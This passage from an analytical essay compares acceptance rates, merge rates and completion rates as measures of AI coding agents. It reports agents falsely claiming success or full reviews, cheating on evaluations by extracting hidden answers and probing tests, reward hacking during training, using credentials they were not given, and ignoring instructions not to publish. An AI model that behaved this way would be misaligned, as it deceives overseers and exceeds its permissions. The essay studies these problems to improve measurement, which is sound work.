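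It is less clear whether developers have become better at judging the size of the effect. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much, but METR's *Featured Research* gives "reasons to be skeptical of the magnitude". For a report published in November, METR looked at informal polls of Anthropic's staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers. So developers who feel faster in late 2026 probably are,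 but their estimates of how much faster are still a poor basis for validating another measure.

### What the tool shows, and to whom

An acceptance rate also depends on its denominator, the number of suggestions shown, which the maker largely controls. In the 2022 study, Copilot showed a suggestion at only about 15% of the moments its software identified as possible openings for one. A maker could raise the rate by showing only short, safe suggestions, but users would lose the ambitious ones that sometimes save real work. Ziegler and colleagues point out that if a tool cut each suggestion in half and offered the halves one after the other, one acceptance would probably become two, with hardly any more rejections and no benefit to the user.

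The rate also varies with the work and the person. American Copilot users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during working hours. Ziegler and colleagues found that the hour itself mattered very little, but that it did matter whether it was one of the user's usual hours. People who normally program on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they worked at a weekend, which counts against the explanation that people accept more at weekends because they are more relaxed.

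At Zoominfo, acceptance ranged from about 14% to 32% across programming languages, with low rates for HTML, CSS, JSON and SQL. A team that moves from database queries to TypeScript could therefore see its acceptance rate rise by several percentage points with no change in the tool or in how carefully developers read its suggestions. Developers using VS Code also accepted suggested lines at about 1.5 times the rate of those using JetBrains editors, and Bakal and colleagues don't know why.

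These problems mostly affect comparisons between teams, products or periods. They matter much less in an experiment where a maker randomly assigns similar users to two versions of a model and keeps the same rules for showing suggestions. Such experiments remain the best use of the measure.

### Approving an agent's edits and commands

Agents weaken the case more seriously, because they often edit files without asking the user to accept the change. When an agent does ask, it may be for permission to edit a file or to run a command, and the user sees much less of what a command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that tools show a preview of the diff for file edits, but most requests to run a command show only the raw command on a single line. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, although the script could do almost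 anything.

The most direct recent evidence on how closely people review coding agents' actions is a survey of 203 users from August and September 2026. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked how often users approved seven types of action without close review. Of those surveyed, 64% did so often for at least one type. The share was highest for access to the internet and outside services (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

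About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents generated, but they were not much more careful about agents' actions than the other respondents. Of the careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Respondents who inspected diffs were more careful about some risky actions, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. But those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

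Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-generated code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Such approvals reflect the time a rewrite would take more than the quality of the code. In METR's 2025 trial, 75% of developers said they read every line of AI code. But those developers were experts working on their own projects, so the difference between the two surveys doesn't establish that people have become less careful.

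These percentages are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues discarded almost two thirds of the submissions they received, many because people had finished implausibly fast. Approving a familiar command at a glance can also be reasonable. I would treat the percentages as rough, but if people exaggerate in such a survey, they probably exaggerate how careful they are.

Many users let the agent act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31. Some of these users had turned the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. People chose whether to make a report, so the sample can't show how common automatic approval is. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission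 decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Some users still watch the agent after turning on automatic approval. Experienced users of Claude Code turn it on more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage records that Wu and colleagues cite. This may be a sensible way to supervise an agent, but it makes the acceptance rate a less reliable measure, because when these users disapprove they stop the agent, and the rate doesn't count that as a rejected edit.

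### What the shop's developer could catch

Suppose the developer at the shop uses an agent in her editor that asks before every edit and every command. She has the best chance of catching the special-cased fix and the loosened test, because the whole problem is in the edit she has to approve. If she reads the diff and rejects it, the acceptance rate has worked as its defenders say it should. But she may not notice the problem. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and an agent could easily present the loosened test as a repair to an unreliable one.

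With the overclaimed fix, she can see that the code subtracts four hours from every time, but she has to think of winter to see why that is wrong. The false report is harder to catch. The agent writes it after she has accepted the edit, so her acceptance can't be a judgement on it. If she approved each command herself, she might remember that the agent ran only one test. She can then undo the change, but the acceptance is already in the log.

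She can't catch the problem with the found-credential fix by reviewing the edit, because the code is correct and she would be right to accept it. She can catch it only earlier, when the agent asks to run the command that reads the customer database. If the command names the database, she may well stop it, but if the agent has put the query in a script, the prompt may show only the script's name. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way when a user denies permission, so refusing might not stop the agent either. Claude Code's accept rate will record only the good edit that followed, whatever she decides about the command.

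## The case for counting merged pull requests

An agent that writes straight into files may never ask anyone to accept a suggestion, but someone with permission must still merge its work into the main code. The team then has to maintain that code and build on it. Supporters of counting merges therefore think a merge is closer to delivered value than an accepted suggestion. A maintainer who merges a change that breaks something will have to answer for it, whereas a developer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later without consequence.

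A merge is a judgement on the whole change. Unlike accepting a suggestion, it means the same thing whichever tool wrote the code. Teams merged pull requests long before they had agents, so a buyer can compare an agent's record with her own staff's.

Anthropic argues for counting merged pull requests from its own experience. *Comprendere l'impatto di Claude Code con le metriche di contribuzione*, which announced the merged-code figures on the Claude Code dashboard, reports that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% as Anthropic's staff adopted Claude Code. Its teams now write 70–90% of their code with the tool's help. Anthropic concedes that pull requests are "an incomplete measure of developer velocity", but has found them a close proxy for what engineering teams care about, such as shipping features and fixing bugs. It advises customers to use the figures alongside their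 existing measures.

The 67% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Claude Code from anything else that changed at the company. It also measures merged pull requests per engineer, not the share of pull requests that get merged. An engineer who starts splitting each change into two pull requests doubles her count without delivering anything more.

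Figures for all of GitHub are much larger and more recent. According to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), published on 28 October, more than 40% of September's pull requests began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the September number at 110 million, about six times the March number.

A Japanese summary of the report, @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), also gives the share of pull requests that developers merged within two weeks. This share rose from 83% in February to 90% in September for pull requests with agent involvement, and was about 86% in both months for the rest. Trivial one-file edits probably don't explain the result, because 87% of the pull requests with agent involvement changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

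This is good evidence that developers now merge most of what agents propose, but weaker evidence that agents' work has become better than people's. The comparison group is pull requests where GitHub detected no agent, so it may include some agent work. About 55% of all commits since June came from new repositories, where the person who merges a change will often be the one who asked the agent for it and may have nobody else to satisfy.

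### What maintainers notice that tests miss

Merges add little to a test result unless the people who merge notice things that tests don't. The best evidence that they do comes from a March 2026 METR study that used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An agent tries to fix each issue, and an automated grader runs tests on the result. METR asked maintainers of the projects whether they would merge solutions by five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5).

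Four active maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI pull requests, 265 of which had passed the grader, and 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged. They were not told which were which. They accepted each one or requested changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and estimated how much progress it had made towards being mergeable.

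The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human pull requests, although the projects had once merged all of them. METR therefore treats 68% as the highest score a model could be expected to reach. If maintainers would merge a model's solutions to 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34 divided by 68, or 50%. The grader's score needs no adjustment because all the human solutions pass its tests. If the same model passes those tests on 70% of the issues, the gap between the two scores is 36 points before the adjustment (70 minus 34) and 20 after it (70 minus 50).

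Across the five models, the gap averaged 34.9 points before adjusting for inconsistent reviewing and 24.2 points after. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

The 68% is uncertain because it is based on 47 pull requests, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this. By the usual formula for a proportion, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The 34% in the example would become 62% with a baseline of 55%, or 42% with a baseline of 81%. Even at 55%, the average gap would still be around 16 points, so a different baseline would be unlikely to eliminate it.

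Differences in taste don't seem to explain it either. The maintainers rated the human pull requests 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of their refusals must have been about details. METR tried a more lenient standard, counting a solution as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there. The models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

The maintainers could choose from three main reasons for refusing:

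- *Core functionality*: the change doesn't properly fix the issue, or it has bugs.
- *Breaks other code*: the change causes a fault somewhere else in the project.
- *Code quality*: the code is long-winded, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Refusals over core functionality are the best argument for counting merges rather than passing tests, because the tests passed but someone who knew the project could see that the problem was still there. The special-cased fix in the export job would belong in this group. The balance of reasons also changed between models. The number of acceptable solutions was barely higher for Claude Opus 4 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. All three reasons for refusal concern the finished code, not a maintainer's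 view of how the agent produced it.

METR doesn't claim that the gap shows a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their work after feedback, and better prompting might remove many of the faults. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers had no continuous integration and may have recognised some of the human solutions. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

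The results cover one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and the newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from September 2025. The gap appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year, but that trend was only weakly significant and mostly disappeared when METR kept only the models that were the best when released. These figures are not a sound basis for estimating how much of a late-2026 agent's work maintainers would refuse.

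These were also first decisions on changes that nobody was going to use. In a real project, a maintainer who asks for revisions often merges the pull request later, and that merge counts as a success no matter who revised it.

### Merge rates from the AIDev dataset

Researchers who want data on real merge decisions mostly use *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a public dataset. It covers 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) had opened on GitHub by 1 August 2025. For closer study, it also provides a curated set of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is roughly a bookmark from a GitHub user). This set includes reviews, comments and the code changes, and a language model has sorted the pull requests by type of task.

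Codex opened 65% of the pull requests in the curated set and Claude Code only 1.4%, so most overall figures from AIDev largely reflect Codex. They also reflect agents as they were in mid-2025. GitHub's count for September 2026 alone is more than a hundred times the size of the full dataset.

Two studies calculate merge rates from the same curated set of pull requests. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) keeps nearly all of the set and divides the number of merged pull requests by the number opened. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) keeps 7,156 pull requests and divides the number merged by the number closed, whether merged or not.

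| Agent | Documentation, merged / opened | New features, merged / opened | Bug fixes, merged / opened | All tasks, merged / opened | All tasks, merged / closed (filtered set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92% | 81% | 82% | 83% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 74% | 60% | 68% | 65% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 75% | 57% | 57% | 59% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 71% | 54% | 43% | 54% | 61.6% |
| Copilot | 61% | 38% | 42% | 43% | 68.0% |

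The "all tasks, merged / opened" column weights Rahman and colleagues' rate for each type of task by its number of pull requests. Their own averages weight every type of task equally, which affects Claude Code most. It scores 66% by their method because five pull requests about continuous integration count as much as 250 for new features.

In both studies, maintainers merged a higher share of documentation pull requests than of feature pull requests. Pinna and colleagues find that maintainers merged 82.1% of closed pull requests for documentation and 66.1% of those for new features. Routine maintenance had the highest merge rate of the common task types (84.0%), and performance improvements had one of the lowest (55.4%). Pinna and colleagues suggest that agents may do better on well-structured tasks, but also note that reviewers may be less strict about documentation. A merge rate can't distinguish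 between these explanations.

### Why studies rank the same agents differently

Codex comes first in both studies, but Copilot moves from a clear last place to fourth, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 10. None of the agents changed between the studies, so the difference comes from which pull requests the researchers counted.

Pinna and colleagues kept only closed pull requests that came from projects with one of two permissive licences and had received a review or comment from someone other than their creator. These filters removed 91% of Codex's pull requests but only 56% of Copilot's. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 98.2% of Codex's pull requests, which partly explains the difference. The filtered merge rate for Codex therefore describes a small and unusual part of its work. Leaving out open pull requests can also raise an agent's rate considerably if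 maintainers had not yet dealt with many of them when data collection ended.

Merge rates vary with the filter used. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) uses closed requests from repositories with at least 500 stars, of which 6,774 of 11,048 (61%) were merged. The overall rate is 69% in Pinna and colleagues' filtered set and about 72% of all opened requests in Rahman and colleagues' nearly complete set. Researchers also identify agents' work in different ways. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that AIDev relies on bot accounts, labels and commit metadata, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) searches for standard prefixes in branch names, such as "codex/".

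#### Task mix

An agent can also lead because it gets easier work. Suppose two agents, A and B, each open 100 pull requests:

| | Documentation | New features | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 64 of 80 merged (80%) | 10 of 20 merged (50%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |
| Agent B | 17 of 20 merged (85%) | 48 of 80 merged (60%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

B does better at both documentation and features, but A leads overall by nine points because most of A's work was documentation. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If each agent had done 50 of each, B would have led 72.5% to 65%.

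Task mix differs between real agents. In Pinna and colleagues' data, bug fixes make up 41.6% of Copilot's work, perhaps because maintainers assign it issues. More than half of Claude Code's pull requests are for new features.

But task mix explains almost none of the large gap between Codex and Copilot in the table of merge rates. If Copilot had done Codex's mix of tasks and kept its own merge rate on each type of task, its overall rate would still have been 43%. Comparing agents task by task is sensible, but it isn't enough to make the comparison fair. When Pinna and colleagues compared agents this way, with a strict correction for the number of statistical tests, only 6 of 64 comparisons showed a clear difference, and five of those were about bug fixes.

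Merge rates also depend on the period measured. Devin's rose from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks, even as it took on more features. Over the 11 weeks for which all five agents have data, Devin and Copilot tie at 68.0%, so Devin's last place in the filtered set comes from its earlier months.

#### Repositories and the people in them

Some projects merge nearly everything and others very little. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied how much this affects agents' merge rates in AIDev repositories with at least ten agent pull requests. Of these 392 repositories, 285 received pull requests from only one of the five agents. If Codex has a high merge rate in a lenient project where no other agent has worked, the rate doesn't show whether Codex or the project is responsible.

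Rejection depends more on the repository for agents' pull requests than for people's. Russo compared the two in the same 280 repositories. In his model, differences between repositories account for 27% of the variation in rejection for agents' pull requests and 13% for people's. He also notes that pull requests in the same repository tend to have similar outcomes, so studies that treat each one as independent overstate their certainty. Pinna and colleagues acknowledge that their tests assume independence.

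Merge rates may also depend on who opens the pull request. Copilot and Devin work through their own bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the developer who launched them. That developer may already have looked at the code and discarded some failed attempts, which would never enter the dataset. Copilot's cloud agent can push commits to a draft pull request as it works, so its failures are more likely to be recorded. This could explain a good part of Copilot's low merge rate, although none of these studies tests it.

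The person who launches the agent often belongs to the project. Russo found that repository owners or members launched at least 43.8% of agent pull requests but wrote only 27.8% of human ones. The person who decides to merge may therefore be responsible for the code, as the case for merges requires, but may also be the person who launched the agent. The launcher's role explained only about a tenth of the variation between repositories in how often they rejected agents' work.

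A buyer can best compare agents by having them work on similar tasks in her own repositories over the same weeks. Published rankings can't replace this comparison. Russo suggests a trial period in which an agent is judged against the repository's human pull requests, but he bases this proposal on waiting times and hasn't yet tested whether it predicts later results.

### Rejected and abandoned requests

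A low merge rate is often a poor guide to the quality of the work. In the human baseline of METR's study, maintainers rejected 32% of changes that the same projects had previously accepted, so a rejection can depend on who reviews the change and when.

A pull request may be closed without merging even though nobody refused the change. Some projects automatically close pull requests after a period without activity, and Russo couldn't distinguish these closures from human decisions in the records. A maintainer can also apply the code outside GitHub and close the original request, which then looks like a rejection although the project uses the code.

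Other people's changes can keep a pull request from being merged. A merge conflict occurs when a pull request and a newer change to the main code alter the same lines, so someone has to reconcile them. Russo cites conflict rates from 15.4% for Copilot to 32.3% for Codex. A conflict may lead a busy maintainer to abandon a request, but it is weak evidence of whether the code was right when the agent wrote it. Codex, for example, has both the highest conflict rate and the highest merge rate.

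Developers may also ask for more than they intend to keep, because an agent's attempt takes them so little effort. Suppose the shop's developer gives the export job to three agents at once, and all three open a pull request with the proper fix. She merges the easiest to read and closes the other two, so the merge rate is only 33%. If she instead asks for a quick version to see whether the accountants like the new file, and they decide they don't need it, the rate is zero.

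## The case that a finished task does not show how it was finished

A person decides whether to accept a suggestion or merge a pull request, but a task can count as done without any such decision. Critics of the task completion rate argue that "done" covers several different events, each with its own errors. They add that a task can be done in all of these senses even if the agent completed it in a way its user would have refused.

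### Four meanings of "done"

In the simplest case, a task counts as done because the agent stopped and reported that it was done. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default stops when it judges the work done. Cursor's cloud agents end each run with one of four statuses (FINISHED, ERROR, CANCELLED or EXPIRED). In Cursor's *Cloud Agents API*, the "result" of a run is the text of the agent's final reply, such as a statement that it added a README file. GitHub lists eight states for a task given to Copilot's cloud agent, including "completed", "failed", "timed_out" and "waiting_for_user". Neither Cursor nor GitHub has a state for a task that the agent finished and the user then rejected.

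An agent's report of its own work can be wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of those sessions. They found that 37% of the reports made at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. A report can get the number of files or the cause of a bug wrong even when the task is done, so 37% is not the rate of tasks falsely reported as complete. But the researchers also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

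Agents that made false claims had often done real work too. In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to GitHub and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the project's main repository, and the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy, so the pull request still lacked the changes.

Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, identifies nine final reports that the record of the run didn't support, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a buyer can mostly trust an agent's report of failure and should check its report of completion.

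Some agents never report failure. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps where the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it stops. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome. With the other two, the agent reported success in 76% of the failed runs that ended with a status. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the percentage is dated. In more recent customer-service runs by models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, 36% of failed runs ended with the agent claiming to have done what the customer wanted.

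A team can instead call a task done when the tests pass. This takes the decision away from the agent, but passing tests don't show that the code works for inputs or conditions the tests don't cover. In another session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup. The plugin passed a test in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally. But the test had used a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin hung again when the user tried the real one. METR's study of maintainers also found that tests leave out much of what a colleague would want from the code.

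A third option is to use another model to check whether the task is finished. In Claude Code, the user can set this up with the `/goal` command by stating a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass". After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which classifies the condition as met, not yet met, or impossible to meet. If it is not yet met, Claude continues working.

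The second model has no stake in the work, which is an advantage. But it runs no commands and reads no files, so it can be wrong about anything Claude hasn't brought into the conversation. Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate, and to add any constraints that matter, such as that no other test file changes. For the shop's export job, all five endings would meet the condition "the export test passes". If the developer added that no test file may change, the second model could rule out the loosened test, but only if the edit was visible in the conversation.

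Advani's results give some reason for caution about such judges. He asked five models to tell real successes from false ones in customer-service runs, using five different prompts. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. None scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges relied heavily on how confident the agent sounded, rating runs with words like "successfully" as more complete whether or not the agent had succeeded. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may well do better.

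Finally, a task may count as done when the user accepts the result. She can catch a misunderstanding that no test covers, but she can be wrong about anything she hasn't tried. Yang and colleagues open with a case in which an agent claimed to have fixed missing database tables. The user restarted the server, saw the same errors and complained. The agent then found that its new code discarded every instruction for creating the tables. That fault appeared at the first restart. The winter error in the overclaimed fix won't affect the shop's accounts until the clocks change in November.

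False successes also seem to be less common when users can check the result themselves. In Advani's telecoms tasks, where a simulated customer could independently check the state of the service, false successes made up 3% of failures, compared with 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail. The three sets of tasks differ in other ways, so Advani regards independent checking as a promising defence that needs more testing.

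### Two routes with the same record

A better test or a more careful user would fix many of these errors. The critics' main argument applies even when there is no error of this kind, and the task is done in all four senses:

1. A completion rate comes from a record of how tasks ended. For each task, the record may hold a status, the test results, the final code and the user's decision.
2. Two runs can take different routes to the same ending. In the export job, the proper fix and the found-credential fix produce the same code, pass the same tests and please the same developer.
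3. If the record covers only the ending, the two runs leave the same record.
4. Any statistic is a calculation on the record, and the same calculation on the same input gives the same answer.
5. So no statistic that anyone computes from this record can separate the two runs.

Let R(a) be the record of run a. If runs a and b have the same record, so that R(a) = R(b), then f(R(a)) = f(R(b)) for every function f. This holds whether f is a simple percentage or a model trained on millions of tasks. More data reduces random error, but it can't recover information that was never recorded. Splitting the results by team or programming language doesn't help either, because the two runs go into the same group.

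Large numbers of runs might still give a hint. For example, agents that take shortcuts may finish unusually quickly. But the record would have to include the time taken, and then the two runs would no longer have the same record. Someone would also have to read some of the fast runs to find out whether the agents took shortcuts or the tasks were just easy.

The argument shows that a completion rate can hide objectionable routes, but not how often it does. The most direct figures come from customer service, where agents have written rules to follow. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, which scores agents on results such as whether the database ends in the right state. An agent that skips a required authorisation can therefore score the same as one that follows every step. A judging model compared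 each whole run with the rules and found that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained a violation. Cao and colleagues call these "corrupt successes".

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the successor to τ-bench. Of 58 runs with a perfect score, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. The rules included asking the customer for confirmation and checking the result after an action.

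Neither study shows how often coding agents use objectionable methods. Cao and colleagues' count of violations includes false statements to customers about company policy as well as forbidden actions. Some of the rules are minor, and a long run gives an agent many chances to break one. But the violations were common, and the outcome scores did not reflect them.

### When evaluators looked at the runs

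METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example in coding of how much it can matter how a model completes a task. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

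The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR can measure reliably |

An evaluator who looked only at the final results would have had to use the figure in the last row, which is more than 20 times the figure in the first. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in users' own projects.

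METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions.

Cursor had a similar problem while training its own model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which an agent removes a feature from working software and leaves the rest working. Composer then has to write the feature again, and it earns a reward if the original tests pass.

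As Composer improved, it found unintended ways to pass the tests. In one case, it found a leftover cache from a Python code checker, worked out the file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct an interface that it was supposed to work without. The tests could not reveal either workaround, because they check only whether the new code works. Cursor discovered the problem by using agents to monitor training runs, but doesn't report how many runs were affected.

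Like a benchmark agent's retrieval of a published fix, these routes were objectionable because of the task's purpose, which here was to train the model to write code. In real use, a good result can also come with a plain breach of instructions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model posted its work to public GitHub although its user had told it not to.

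### Routes that change the ending

The same-record argument applies only to routes that leave the same record. Many objectionable routes leave different code or different behaviour, and a better check of the finished work can catch those. Three of the four objectionable endings of the export job are of this kind, at least in part:

| Ending | Check on the finished work that would catch it | Record of the run that would catch it |
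|---|---|---|
| Special-cased fix | Run the test with a different order | The edit that adds the special case |
| Loosened test | Run the original test on the final code | The edit to the test |
| Found-credential fix | None | The command that read the customer database |
| Overclaimed fix | Test an order from late on a January night | The test commands, compared with the agent's report |

The overclaimed fix is only partly an example of this. If the agent had written the proper fix and then falsely claimed to have run the full test suite, checking the code would not have revealed the false claim.

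We have good evidence that better checks can catch many wrong solutions. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark from METR's maintainer study. They added tests for lines of code that the original tests never ran, and tests to reject plausible but wrong fixes written by a language model. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (20%). The best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

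One issue required a program to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 solutions without the conversion passed. This omission looks like ordinary incomplete work, and we can't tell from the new tests whether any of the 2,184 solutions involved deliberate special-casing. Language models wrote the new tests, so some rejections may be mistaken, although Yu and colleagues loosened the tests that rejected correct alternatives.

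Impossible tasks, like those Anthropic gave Opus 4.6, also expose hacking, because passing one is evidence of it. But a company can't fill its list of real work with impossible tasks.

These checks considerably reduce the number of routes to a finished task that can go unnoticed. But they make a completion rate more informative only if someone runs them before the task is counted as done.

### An A/B test that favours the wrong agent

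Suppose a company tries two agents on the same 100 tasks. Agent A completes 70 properly and reports that it couldn't do the other 30. Agent B completes the same 70, reports failure on 20, and finishes the remaining 10 by special-casing. Users notice 2 of the 10 special cases and reject them. The company's dashboard counts a task as complete if the agent marks it as done and no user rejects it.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
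|---|---|---|
| Properly completed | 70 | 70 |
| Special-cased, not noticed | 0 | 8 |
| Special-cased, noticed and rejected | 0 | 2 |
| Failures that the agent admits | 30 | 20 |
| **Completion rate on the dashboard** | **70%** | **78%** |
| Properly completed, as a share of tasks the agent marked done | 100% | 87.5% |

The dashboard puts B eight points ahead, although B has done no more useful work than A and has left eight hidden faults. A careful analyst would be even more wrongly confident that B is better, because the agents' dashboard results differ on eight tasks and all eight favour B. If neither agent were better, the chance of all eight favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%.

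If the company then adds a measure that finds a fraction *d* of the eight hidden special cases, and stops counting those tasks as complete, B's score becomes 78 − 8*d*. Even if the measure finds all eight, B's score falls only to 70, which ties with A. To put A ahead, the company must treat a special-cased task as worse than an admitted failure.

Let *k* be the penalty for each special case that the measure finds, in units of one completed task. B's score is then 78 − 8*d*(1 + *k*), and A wins if *d*(1 + *k*) is greater than 1:

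- If the measure finds all eight, any penalty above zero is enough.
- If it finds four, the penalty must be more than one completed task.
- If it finds two, the penalty must be more than three.

The company could also reverse the result without detecting any more special cases if it penalised the two that users already noticed by more than four completed tasks each. To do so, it would need to know why the users rejected the work.

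False alarms matter less here because both agents have the same 70 good solutions. A measure that wrongly flags a few of them should affect both agents about equally, apart from luck.

Some penalty seems reasonable, because the developer knows that work remains when A admits a failure, but if B hides one, the shop may send its accountants wrong files for months. Yang and colleagues found that dealing with a false claim that a user had challenged took a median of three further messages from the user and under six minutes of recorded agent time, excluding the time users spent thinking and typing. Those users had already noticed the problem, so the figures are of little use for estimating the harm from a fault that nobody notices.

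If B had instead used credentials it wasn't given for those ten tasks and then written correct code, it really would have completed more tasks. The company would have to decide whether it wanted them done that way, but checking the code would not show that B had used those credentials.

### What to record instead

People persuaded by this argument usually want to keep a record of the run. The most basic record is the tool-call log, which lists each action the agent took through its software, with the input and output. Cursor's cloud agents already provide one while they work. It names the tool used in each call, such as one for reading a file or running a terminal command, and includes the input and output unless they are too large.

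In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used such logs to work out which files' contents had reached the model during a review. They asked agents to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. Each set was small enough for the model to hold in full, and the commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line tools. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

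Across 1,140 runs with 12 models, the agents covered every file in only 32%. In 80% of the incomplete runs, the final response was misleading, because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The models differed in how they misled:

| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs that claimed a full review | Incomplete runs that didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
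| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% |

All of these runs could have counted as completed reviews. Yet agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. The log shows that some of a file's text reached the model, but not that the model considered it carefully. Smyth and colleagues asked the agents to describe the scope of their review, and an agent without that instruction might make fewer explicit claims.

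A list of the commands an agent ran would expose other false reports. In *AgentSWE*, six reports on newly built agents lacked support, and four of them gave assurances about code whose final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program worked on both development cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. A simple program could flag many such reports by checking whether any test ran after the last edit. As with approval prompts, though, someone would have to open a script to learn much from the command that ran it.

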